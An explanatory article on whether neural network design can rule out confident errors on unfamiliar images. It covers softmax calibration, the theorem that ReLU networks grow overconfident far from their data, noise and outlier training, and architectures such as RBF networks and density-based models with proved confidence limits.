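# Can a model's architecture rule out confident errors on unfamiliar inputs?

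## What the claim says and what would count as meeting it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until their outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. The classifier also gives each label a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the chance that the label is right. This interpretation is fairly accurate for pictures that resemble the training examples, but it can be badly wrong for others.

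In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs of things missing from ImageNet-1K, a standard training dataset with a thousand object classes. They report that ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled a photosphere, the bright surface of a star, "jellyfish" with 99% confidence. It labelled verdigris, the green crust on weathered copper, "jigsaw puzzle", also with 99% confidence. None of the available labels was correct for either photograph, so the network's confidence should have been low.

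*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) traced one form of the problem to the design of the networks and concluded that it "can only be resolved by changing the architecture". A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and their order, fixed before training sets any weights. The paper's conclusion concerned inputs extremely far from the training data. A photosphere is a photograph with ordinary pixel values, so a fix for the extreme case might not have helped with it.

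### From scores to confidence

A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class on its list. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence is the highest of these, 0.67. Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits and rises fast as they widen. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give a confidence of 0.99.

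Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". With K classes, the confidence can never drop below 1/K. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the implicit premise behind this the closed set assumption. For a model trained on cats and dogs, the assumption is that every input is a cat or a dog.

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. This probability is taken over a distribution of inputs, so the same model can be well calibrated on one distribution and poorly calibrated on another.

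No finite test set can check the condition at every p. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is how many of them fall in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. An invented example with 100 predictions and three bins:

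| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.12. The model is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the top one. If the same 100 predictions go in a single bin, average confidence is 0.75, accuracy is 0.69, and the ECE falls to 0.06 because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes ECE as a biased estimate that depends strongly on the number of bins. Using finer bins has its own drawback, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out, because sparsely filled bins make the estimate noisier.

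Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were overconfident even on familiar test images, and *V-ECE* (2026) reports that later architectures have only partly corrected this. When pictures show things outside the network's classes, every answer is wrong, so accuracy is zero in every bin and the ECE equals the average confidence. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and ran it on photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.80, so its ECE on those photographs was also 0.80. No ten-class softmax could have had an ECE below 0.10 on them, because its top class always gets a probability of at least 0.10.

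### What an unfamiliar input can be

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. The term covers situations that call for quite different responses.

Sometimes the object is on the list but looks unusual, for example because of fog or an odd background. The best response is then to give the right answer, and the second best is to make a mistake with low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues built a test set of such pictures, ImageNet-A. They estimate that people score about 90% on it. DenseNet-121, a network of conventional design, scored about 2%. ResNet-50 labels one picture of a fox squirrel "sea lion" with 99% confidence. These figures overstate how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the team kept pictures that ResNet-50 had already got wrong. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925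 passed that filter, and further selection left 80.

Verdigris and the photosphere come from the companion set, ImageNet-O, whose 2,000 pictures show classes absent from the list, so no label can be right. A model responds correctly if it spreads its probabilities nearly evenly or separately flags the input as unfamiliar. Some of the classes are very similar to listed ones, such as Tyrannosaurus, which is close to ImageNet's triceratops. This set has the same selection bias, since its makers kept pictures that ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence.

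Other inputs have no connection to the task at all. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates images and keeps the ones that score highest, to produce pictures that people cannot recognise. Some looked like television static, yet a network trained on ImageNet labelled them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. With static, the search reached 99% for only 45 of the thousand classes, and the median confidence was about 22%. Images with regular patterns scored much higher. The correct response is again to spread probability evenly across the classes or to flag the input, and for these images that seems like it should be easy.

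Near OOD usually means inputs that resemble the training data, such as the Tyrannosaurus, and far OOD means inputs that do not, such as static. Confidence does not always fall from near to far. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.764 on CIFAR-100, a collection of images of other everyday things, and 0.825 on random noise.

### Low confidence, detection and being right

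Low confidence is different from detecting that an input is unfamiliar, because a classifier can be unsure about a familiar input or confident about an unfamiliar one. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. A digit classifier should be unsure about it, even though it is a familiar kind of picture. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the answer itself is uncertain. If the same classifier is given a picture of a shirt, its uncertainty should be epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has not learned.

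A detector can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs even when the model's confidence is high on both. The standard measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one; guessing scores 50%. Suppose a model gives every familiar picture a confidence of 0.99 and every unfamiliar one 0.95. Ranking by confidence then gives an AUROC of 100%, but anyone who reads the 0.95 as the chance of being right is still badly misled. Milder versions occur in practice. A network that Hein and colleagues trained on house numbers had an AUROC of 93.8% against CIFAR-10 pictures, although its average confidence on those pictures was 0.73.

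A network may correctly label a dragonfly on a strange background, in which case high confidence is not a fault. A design that lowers confidence on everything unfamiliar loses these confident correct answers. Valdenegro-Toro treats OOD detection and OOD generalisation, the attempt to stay accurate on changed inputs, as different problems with very different methods. A claim about confident errors involves both, since either lowering the confidence or correcting the answer removes the error.

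### What the design fixes and what it leaves to training

Textbooks often divide the methods for improving confidence into two groups. Valdenegro-Toro, for instance, separates changes to a model's structure or training from corrections to its finished outputs. This question also requires separating structure from training. A structural guarantee is a property that holds for every setting of the weights that training could produce, and only the architecture can supply one.

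The radial basis function (RBF) network has a guarantee of this sort. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training example, and every bump fades towards zero with distance. Far enough from all the examples, all the logits are close to zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Training can change the height of the bumps, but they still fade to zero at any finite height.

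Training, by contrast, makes some behaviour likely without guaranteeing it. Nothing in the design of ordinary softmax confidence should make it respond to unfamiliar pictures, yet Pearce and colleagues report that it detects them with AUROCs between 75% and 99% across datasets and architectures. They also trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit and tested whether its confidence separated digits from pictures of clothing. With all weights free to learn, AUROC was 98.6%. When they froze the last layer in an awkward arrangement and trained the rest, AUROC fell to 69.5%, while accuracy on digits fell only from 99.5% to 99.3%. Good detection therefore depended on where training happened to put the last layer, and testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

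Engineers add temperature scaling after training. They divide every logit by a single number T, which they choose using held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51, while the top class stays the same. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective, but they assumed that the held-out data and the later inputs come from the same distribution, which isn't true of unfamiliar inputs.

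### Four versions of the claim

The claim that architecture can rule out confident errors on unfamiliar inputs can mean at least four things, each requiring more than the last on the inputs where models actually make mistakes.

- **(A)** Confidence does not approach 1 at infinity. Take an input and multiply it by larger and larger numbers: whatever the weights, confidence stays below some limit short of 1.
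- **(B)** Confidence is near uniform beyond a stated distance. Every input farther than r from all training examples gets a probability within ε of 1/K for each of the K classes, and a formula gives r.
- **(C)** Confidence is bounded in a region around given unfamiliar inputs. Choose an unfamiliar input and a radius: no input within that radius gets a confidence above a proved limit. Such a limit is a certificate.
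- **(D)** No unfamiliar input ever gets a confident wrong answer. Fix a threshold, say 0.9: whenever an unfamiliar input gets a confidence above it, the label is right.

Version A is a weak requirement, since a network whose confidence levelled off at 0.999 would meet it. Even so, Hein and colleagues proved that standard ReLU networks fail it. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be infinitely far away, and Pearce and colleagues therefore use "far" to mean unfamiliar image collections with pixel values in the normal range. Version A puts no limit on the confidence a network gives the photosphere.

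Version B has a worked-out case in the RBF network. Hein and colleagues showed that it holds for any input whose distance r from the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × log(α / log(1 + Kε))

where γ sets how quickly the bumps fade and α measures how much the learned bump heights differ between classes. Take ten classes, ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and α = 100. Then r is about 2.6, and beyond it every class gets between 0.09 and 0.11. If training makes α a hundred times larger, r grows only to 3.4. So the design fixes the shape of the guarantee while the learned weights decide where it starts. Inside r it leaves confidence free, and a picture of a Tyrannosaurus may well sit inside r.

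Version C concerns a whole region because of an experiment in the same paper. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training of their CIFAR-10 network and trained it to spread its probabilities evenly on them. Average confidence on fresh noise dropped from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. But when they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, the average was 0.985. Low confidence on one input therefore meant very little about confidence on nearby inputs. A second training method, which lowers confidence on the worst input that a search can find in each neighbourhood, reduced that average to 0.112. This is a large improvement but not a certificate, because the search may have missed inputs with higher confidence. Even a real certificate may cover only one trained set of weights. The result can be attributed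 to the architecture only if its design makes such limits available however the network is trained.

Version D is what a user of the classifier would want, and it is the only one of the four that concerns whether the answers are right. No learner can be guaranteed to meet it without assumptions about how unfamiliar inputs relate to familiar ones. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a simple case in which all the training data come from one region and a hidden coin flip sets the label in another, so more data from the first region never help, and a confident answer in the second could be right only by luck.

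The versions are not strictly ordered by strength. Version B implies version A, because an input moving toward infinity eventually passes any distance r. But certificates around a thousand noise images imply nothing about how the model behaves as inputs go to infinity.

### The model that always answers "equal probabilities"

All four versions have a trivial solution. A network that multiplies its logits by zero before the softmax gives every class probability 1/K on every input, familiar or not. This guarantee is structural because it holds whatever the weights are. Version A holds because confidence does not approach 1 at infinity, and version B holds with r = 0 because the probabilities are exactly uniform at every distance. The certificate around any input is 1/K. Since no answer is ever confident, there are also no confident errors.

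Calibration error does not reveal that a model gives every class the same probability on every input. With ten equally common classes, such a model is right one time in ten at a confidence of 0.1, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, using one that always outputs the overall frequency of the answer. A proper scoring rule, a measure whose best expected value is reached only by the true probabilities, does reveal the problem. For example, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is 2.30 for the uniform model on every familiar picture with ten classes, compared with about 0.05 for a model that gives the right class a probability of 0.95.

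Any serious version of the claim must therefore also require the model to be accurate on familiar inputs, and confident on them often enough to be useful. One measure of this confidence is coverage, the share of inputs the model answers if it abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold. The uniform model has zero coverage at a threshold of 0.9. The test must also use pictures that weren't in the training data, because a lookup table that answers confidently on its exact training examples and spreads its probabilities evenly everywhere else would satisfy versions A and B but be useless on a new photograph of a cat.

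How much usefulness a model must give up seems to depend on which inputs the guarantee covers. When Hein and colleagues tried neighbourhood training on a CIFAR-10 network, its confidence on noise fell to the minimum with no visible loss on familiar pictures. Test error was 8.44%, against 8.87% with ordinary training, and average confidence on those pictures was 0.948, against 0.949. But on the other everyday things in CIFAR-100, average confidence was 0.764 with both methods.

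## Why standard networks grow more confident far from their data

Version A requires only that confidence stay below some limit less than 1 as an input moves toward infinity. ReLU networks, one of the most widely used designs, fail even this requirement for nearly every setting of their weights. Hein and colleagues prove this using the fact that, along any ray, each logit eventually changes linearly with distance.

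### A network built from flat pieces

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, uses the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer applies no activation function, and its outputs are the logits.

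For a given input, each unit is either on, passing its sum along unchanged, or off, passing along zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

V has one row per class, which holds the slopes of that class's logit. V and a change when a unit switches on or off. A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine on each. Each region has flat sides and is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convolutions, pooling and the skip connections of networks such as ResNet-50 preserve this structure.

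A very small example network has one input x, one hidden unit and two classes. The first logit is 0.5 × max(0, x) and the second is always 0. The logits differ by 0.5x when x is positive; otherwise the hidden unit outputs 0 and both logits are 0.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that no region has two identical rows in its V, so no two classes have logits with the same slopes within any region. Then, for almost any input x, the softmax probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as α grows. "Almost any" means that the exceptions have zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area.

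The proof first shows that the ray of points αx eventually stays in one region as α grows. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray can change regions only finitely many times.

In this last region V and a are fixed. Writing vₖ for the row of class k, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

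α (vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

Let k be the class with the largest value of vₖ·x. Because the rows all differ, ties for the largest value occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume. Without a tie, the first term is positive for every other class j and grows in proportion to α, while the second term stays constant. The gap between the logit of class k and every other logit therefore grows without limit.

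Softmax turns these gaps into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ e^(−gapⱼ))

where the sum runs over every class except k. As the gaps grow, each exponential shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

In the two-class example, the gap of 1 at x = 2 gives a confidence of 0.73. The gap grows to 5 at x = 10 and 10 at x = 20, which raises the confidence to 0.993 and then 0.99995. If all the training examples lay between −3 and 3, no data would support this rise, which would come only from the network extending the last line it learned.

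The condition on rows excludes cases like the left side of the example, where both rows are zero, and therefore identical, and confidence stays at 0.5 however far x goes. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. A violation in one region would also exempt only the points in that region. To avoid growing confidence along every ray, a network would need exact ties between its leading classes in all the regions that stretch to infinity. Even a slope difference of one millionth would eventually bring confidence to 1. Hein and colleagues left open how training could enforce such ties.

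The same argument works for rays that start at any point, since it uses only convexity. It doesn't apply to radial basis function networks, because their basis functions fade with distance. Averaging several ReLU networks reduces overconfidence only along rays where the networks end up predicting different classes. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), simple Bayesian versions can still be overconfident, though less so.

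### Why a temperature only delays the problem

In the two-class example, temperature scaling shrinks the gap to 0.5x/T. With T = 5, confidence at x = 20 falls from 0.99995 to 0.88, but it reaches 0.99995 again at x = 100. Each level of confidence occurs five times farther out, and confidence still approaches 1 as x grows. Raising T also lowers confidence near the training data, from 0.73 to 0.55 at x = 2.

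Hein and colleagues note that abstaining below a confidence threshold also fails, because confidence passes any threshold below 1 far enough along the ray. A temperature could cancel this growth only if it rose with distance, and the model would then need a way to measure distance.

### Training for low confidence

If the finished outputs can't be repaired, perhaps training can produce better ones. Hein and colleagues call their noise training confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA. Its loss has two parts:

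loss = average cross-entropy on training pictures + λ × average log confidence on noise pictures

The second part is lowest when the network spreads its probabilities evenly over the classes. With λ = 1, noise makes up half of each training batch. Half of the noise pictures are training pictures with shuffled pixels, and the other half are random values. All of them are then blurred and rescaled.

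The neighbourhood training is called adversarial confidence enhancing training, or ACET. Its search around each noise picture takes 40 steps, each in a direction that raises confidence, and can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In these experiments from around 2019, the benefit of both methods varied greatly with the test pictures. The table gives average confidence.

| Trained on | Shown | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
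|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |

A network seems to learn little from noise about images that share the structure of its training set. For example, letters look like digits, and photographs of classrooms are natural images, like CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles.

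*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes fine-tuning a trained classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a large, varied collection of real images, while it continues to learn its own task. The unfamiliar images used for testing came from other collections. Detecting them by softmax confidence improved from an AUROC of 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier fine-tuned with only natural images as outliers became better at flagging emojis and street-sign letters. When the outliers were noise-distorted images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of input no better than before.

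Outlier exposure makes more errors in harder settings. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as training outliers. Standard outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8% on separate test sets, which means it misranked about one in seven pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

None of these methods changes the limit, because they select different weights for the same architecture and the theorem covers all weights without tied rows. The extra loss also applies only to pictures in the normal range, so it doesn't flatten the lines beyond that range. Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying noise pictures by larger and larger factors until confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 with ordinary training and 45.3 with ACET. For CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 with both. For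 handwritten digits, it was 1.5 with ordinary training and 3 × 10¹⁵ with ACET, which is too large to reach in practice but still finite.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) tested outlier exposure on noise multiplied by 10,000, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure accepted all of the distant inputs as familiar, as did an ordinary network. The network trained with outlier exposure also accepted all inputs moved 10,000 units in a random direction.

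They also tested networks with an extra "none of these" class. On CIFAR-10, these networks accepted 20% of the magnified inputs and 40% of those moved in a random direction, averaged over five training runs. The error bars are consistent with one or two runs failing completely and the rest not failing at all. An ordinary extra class adds one more straight line, and whether that line is the highest far from the data depends on the training run.

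### Bounded inputs

Pixel values range only from 0 to 1. If x could not exceed 1 in the two-class example, confidence would never exceed 0.62. So the theorem doesn't show whether confidence on images gets high within the range of possible pixel values.

Hein and colleagues tested this by clipping their magnified noise pictures back into the valid range. At the median CIFAR-10 magnification of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to the maximum, leaving a mostly white picture with some specks. Ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped pictures on every dataset. For networks trained with ACET, the share was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and zero for digits and CIFAR-100, but 50.2% for house numbers. So the mechanism behind the theorem can produce confident errors on valid images. Training can remove many of these errors, even though it can't change the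 limit.

Some systems receive values beyond their training range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm whose camera records brighter pixels than any in its training data.

### Bounded logits

Layer normalization, a common component of modern networks, breaks the theorem's assumptions. For each input, it subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. If all the values grow a thousandfold, so does the standard deviation, and the result stays the same. Rashid and colleagues point out that the later layers, including the logits, then remain bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. This bound holds only if the whole signal passes through the normalization. Batch normalization does not provide it, because after training it divides by fixed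 numbers computed from the training data.

A network with bounded logits meets version A, but the bound may have no practical value. Suppose that 512 normalized values feed straight into the logits, with a learned scale of 1 and no shift. For practically any input, these values form a vector of length √512, or about 22.6. If the weights for two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 22.6. A gap of 20 between two classes is enough to give a confidence of 0.999999998, and larger weights would allow a larger gap.

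Ziomek and colleagues show how much a tighter limit depends on training. They studied idealised, infinitely wide networks that learn to predict a number by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. A single layer normalization anywhere in such a network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, below a limit set by the training data, however distant the input. Without any layer normalization, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. If the weights can instead be any that fit the training data best, layer normalization still limits the output for each setting of the weights, but no single limit holds for all of them, because for any number, some best-fitting weights and some input give a larger output.

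### Smooth activations

Many recent networks replace ReLU with a smooth function, so they have no flat pieces and the proof doesn't apply directly. Their confidence far from the data depends on how that function behaves for large inputs. Tanh levels off on both sides. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a tanh network approaches a constant along every ray. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) adds that the approach is exponentially fast for networks with a single input. Confidence then has a limit below 1, but as with layer normalization, the logit gap may settle at a large value such as 20.

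Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, nearly matches it for large positive and negative inputs. Ziyin and colleagues argue that networks built from such functions also approach straight lines, and if the leading classes have different slopes, the largest softmax probability again tends to 1. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn that results for ReLU don't automatically carry over to smooth functions. A single unit with GELU, an activation common in language models, grows on one side and flattens on the other, which might suggest that a GELU network does the same.

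In one experiment, GELU networks learned to reproduce x², and their outputs were then tracked far outside the training range. In 14 of 15 cases, the output grew on both sides of that range. Some units had positive input weights and others had negative ones, so each side had its own group of growing units. In the exception, every input weight was positive, so the output went flat on the left, as in the two-class example. These networks predicted numbers rather than classes, but their outputs followed straight lines far from the data, as one would expect from Ziyin and colleagues' argument.

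### Why plain confidence still detects many unfamiliar pictures

Softmax confidence is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though it would be useless for this if distance always raised confidence. Pearce and colleagues report that it achieves an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points. One of the two reasons they give is that training tends to spread the classes' weight vectors evenly in the last layer, which leaves a large low-confidence area between them. They disturbed this arrangement in their experiment with frozen weights.

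The other reason is that a deep network's layers learn to respond to features that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar picture usually has few of these features or combines them in unusual ways, so the last layer's feature vector, z, tends to be shorter and to point less directly towards any one class. Each logit is the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of z and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A shorter z therefore scales down all the logits, which lowers confidence in the same way as a higher softmax temperature.

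For K classes with ideally spread weights, Pearce and colleagues derive an approximate formula:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−‖z‖ × (1/(K − 1) + c)))

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and c is its largest cosine with any class. With ten classes, a vector of length 10 that points straight at a class (c = 1) gets a confidence of 0.9999. At length 3 the confidence is 0.76, and if c also drops to 0.5 it is 0.41.

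This also explains why the theorem and the benchmarks seem to disagree. Multiplying an input by α lengthens z roughly in proportion and raises confidence, whereas replacing a digit with a shirt usually shortens z and lowers confidence. Pearce and colleagues argue that two-dimensional illustrations mislead because scaling up a point is the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions, while scaling up an image only makes it brighter, which perhaps shouldn't count as making it unfamiliar. They also gave a digit classifier 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random black-and-white patterns of 9×9 pixels. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but had recognisable features of digits.

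Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar tendency across eight datasets, including one of text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best answer possible without using the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. The features shrank from layer to layer until the networks' built-in constants dominated the output. The supporting theory covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it doesn't conflict with a theorem about infinite rays.

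Kang and colleagues used this tendency by training networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain. Their networks did abstain more often as the inputs became stranger. Training encourages this behavior but doesn't guarantee it, and the researchers found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

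Detecting unfamiliar inputs well doesn't make a network's confidence trustworthy. Pearce and colleagues say that their results don't concern calibration and that they tested only unrelated datasets as unfamiliar inputs.

They also estimated what causes the remaining detection errors. A standard network, trained on each of five datasets and tested on the other four, averaged an AUROC of 88.4%. Of the 11.6 points separating this from a perfect score, they attributed 4.2 to unfamiliar inputs that landed in high-confidence areas beyond the training data, though this figure also includes the effect of ambiguous training examples. They attributed the other 7.4 to feature overlap, where the last layer represents familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same way. On these benchmarks, the extrapolation described in the theorem therefore explained less of the shortfall than feature overlap did. A network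 pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on five other tasks averaged 99.5%, with almost no overlap, though the datasets in each test pair, such as pets and satellite images, were very different from each other.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, agree that plain softmax confidence remains highly competitive as a detector, but they regard it as basically flawed because unfamiliar inputs can share features with familiar ones. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs needs to learn only the features that separate them. If an airplane has one of those features, the classifier may confidently call it a cat, even though the airplane looks nothing like one and all its pixel values are in the normal range.

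## Architectures with proved limits on confidence

Far from the data, a ReLU network's logits change linearly with distance, and softmax turns the widening gaps between them into rising confidence. To prevent this, a design needs a component that shrinks with distance or one that grows faster than linearly. Researchers have proved limits on confidence for several such designs. Some proofs cover only the limit at infinity, some give a distance beyond which the limit on confidence holds, and some bound confidence around a particular image. The proofs also differ in how much they depend on training, and so in how much of the guarantee comes from the architecture.

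### Bumps that fade with distance

The radial basis function (RBF) network has no straight lines at all. Its logit for class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ × exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where xₗ is a training example, αₖₗ is the learned height of its bump for class k, and γ sets how quickly the bumps fade. In the earlier worked example of the bound that Hein and colleagues proved, with ten classes, γ = 1 and α = 100, confidence is at most 0.11 for any input more than 2.64 from the nearest training example.

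For each pair of classes, the differences in bump height are added up over all the training examples, and α is the largest of these totals.

The limit holds because, at distance r from the nearest training example, every bump has shrunk to at most exp(−γr²) of its height, so no two logits can differ by more than α × exp(−γr²). Once r is large enough that this bound is at most log(1 + Kε), softmax cannot give any class a probability above 1/K + ε.

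The network meets versions A and B, and it also provides the certificates that version C requires. If an input lies 3.64 from the nearest training example, every point within 1 of that input is at least 2.64 from all the training examples, so the ceiling of 0.11 applies to all of those points.

But 2.64 is a short distance between pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and two pictures that differ by just 0.05 in every value are already 2.77 apart. A new photograph of a cat will almost always be farther than 2.64 from every training photograph, so this network would be as unsure about the cat as about static. Widening the bumps by setting γ = 0.01, with the same α, increases r to 26.4, but random static usually lies closer than that to some training picture, so the guarantee no longer covers static.

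Distance between images in pixel space is a poor guide to what they show, whatever the value of γ. Designs with a Gaussian process output layer instead measure distance between a network's internal features, so the guarantee depends on the features the network has learned. Hein and colleagues said that proving a result like theirs for a class of neural networks was a very important open problem.

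### Two density models around an ordinary classifier

A year later, Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, offered a solution that keeps the ReLU classifier and changes what happens to its output. Their design, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), adds two density models. One, D_in, estimates how common an input is among familiar pictures, and the other, D_out, does the same for unfamiliar ones. The final probability of class y is

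p(y|x) = [p_net(y|x) × D_in(x) + (λ/K) × D_out(x)] / [D_in(x) + λ × D_out(x)]

where p_net is the ordinary softmax output and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. Where D_in is much larger, the result is close to the network's own answer. Where D_out is much larger, it is close to 1/K for every class. The formula shrinks all the differences between classes by the same factor, so the top class stays the same.

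The classifier's own probability can be at most 1, which gives a ceiling that doesn't depend on the classifier at all. Writing q for D_in / (λ × D_out),

confidence ≤ (1 + Kq) / (K(1 + q))

With ten classes, the ceiling is 0.55 when q is 1 and 0.109 when q is 0.01. Making q shrink far from the data is enough to control confidence there.

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps, which fade with the square of distance. Wide bumps fade more slowly than narrow ones, so the design requires every bump in D_out to be wider than every bump in D_in. Consider a one-dimensional example with ten classes and one bump of each kind, both centred on zero, where the D_in bump has width 1 and the D_out bump has width 2. At the centre the D_in bump is twice as high, and the ceiling on confidence is 0.70. At distance 2 the ceiling is 0.38, and at distance 4 it is 0.104. In general, for two bumps with a shared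 centre, confidence is at most (1 + ε)/K at any distance d from the centre with

d² ≥ 2 × log((K − 1)h / (λε)) / (1/σ² − 1/θ²)

where σ is the width of the D_in bump, θ is the width of the D_out bump and h is the ratio of their heights. For a ceiling of 0.11 in the example, d is 3.72. Meinke and Hein's theorem extends this to many bumps with different centres by adding terms for the distances between the centres and the training pictures.

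Training adjusts the centres and widths together with the classifier, and the loss doesn't keep the D_out bumps wider than the D_in bumps. Meinke and Hein therefore reset the widths after each training step so that every D_out bump is at least twice as wide as the widest D_in bump. The guarantee is then structural, because no training run can break the theorem's condition. CCU meets versions A and B, although the distance at which the guarantee starts depends on the learned bumps.

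The same construction gives certificates for version C. For a ball of radius R around an input, one can evaluate each D_in bump as if the input were R closer to the bump's centre, and each D_out bump as if it were R farther away. The resulting q is at least as large as the q of any point in the ball, so the confidence ceiling it gives holds for the whole ball.

Meinke and Hein used this to test other methods. Around each of 200 images of static, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum, or 0.11 with ten classes. They then searched the same ball for the input that each method scored as most familiar, using 500 steps from each of 50 random starts. The search succeeded if it found an input that the method rated above its median for familiar pictures. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it always succeeded against ordinary training, outlier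 exposure and an average of five networks. It never succeeded against CCU, as the theorem requires, or against ACET, the neighbourhood training described earlier, which has no certificate. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded against ACET in 3.5% of cases.

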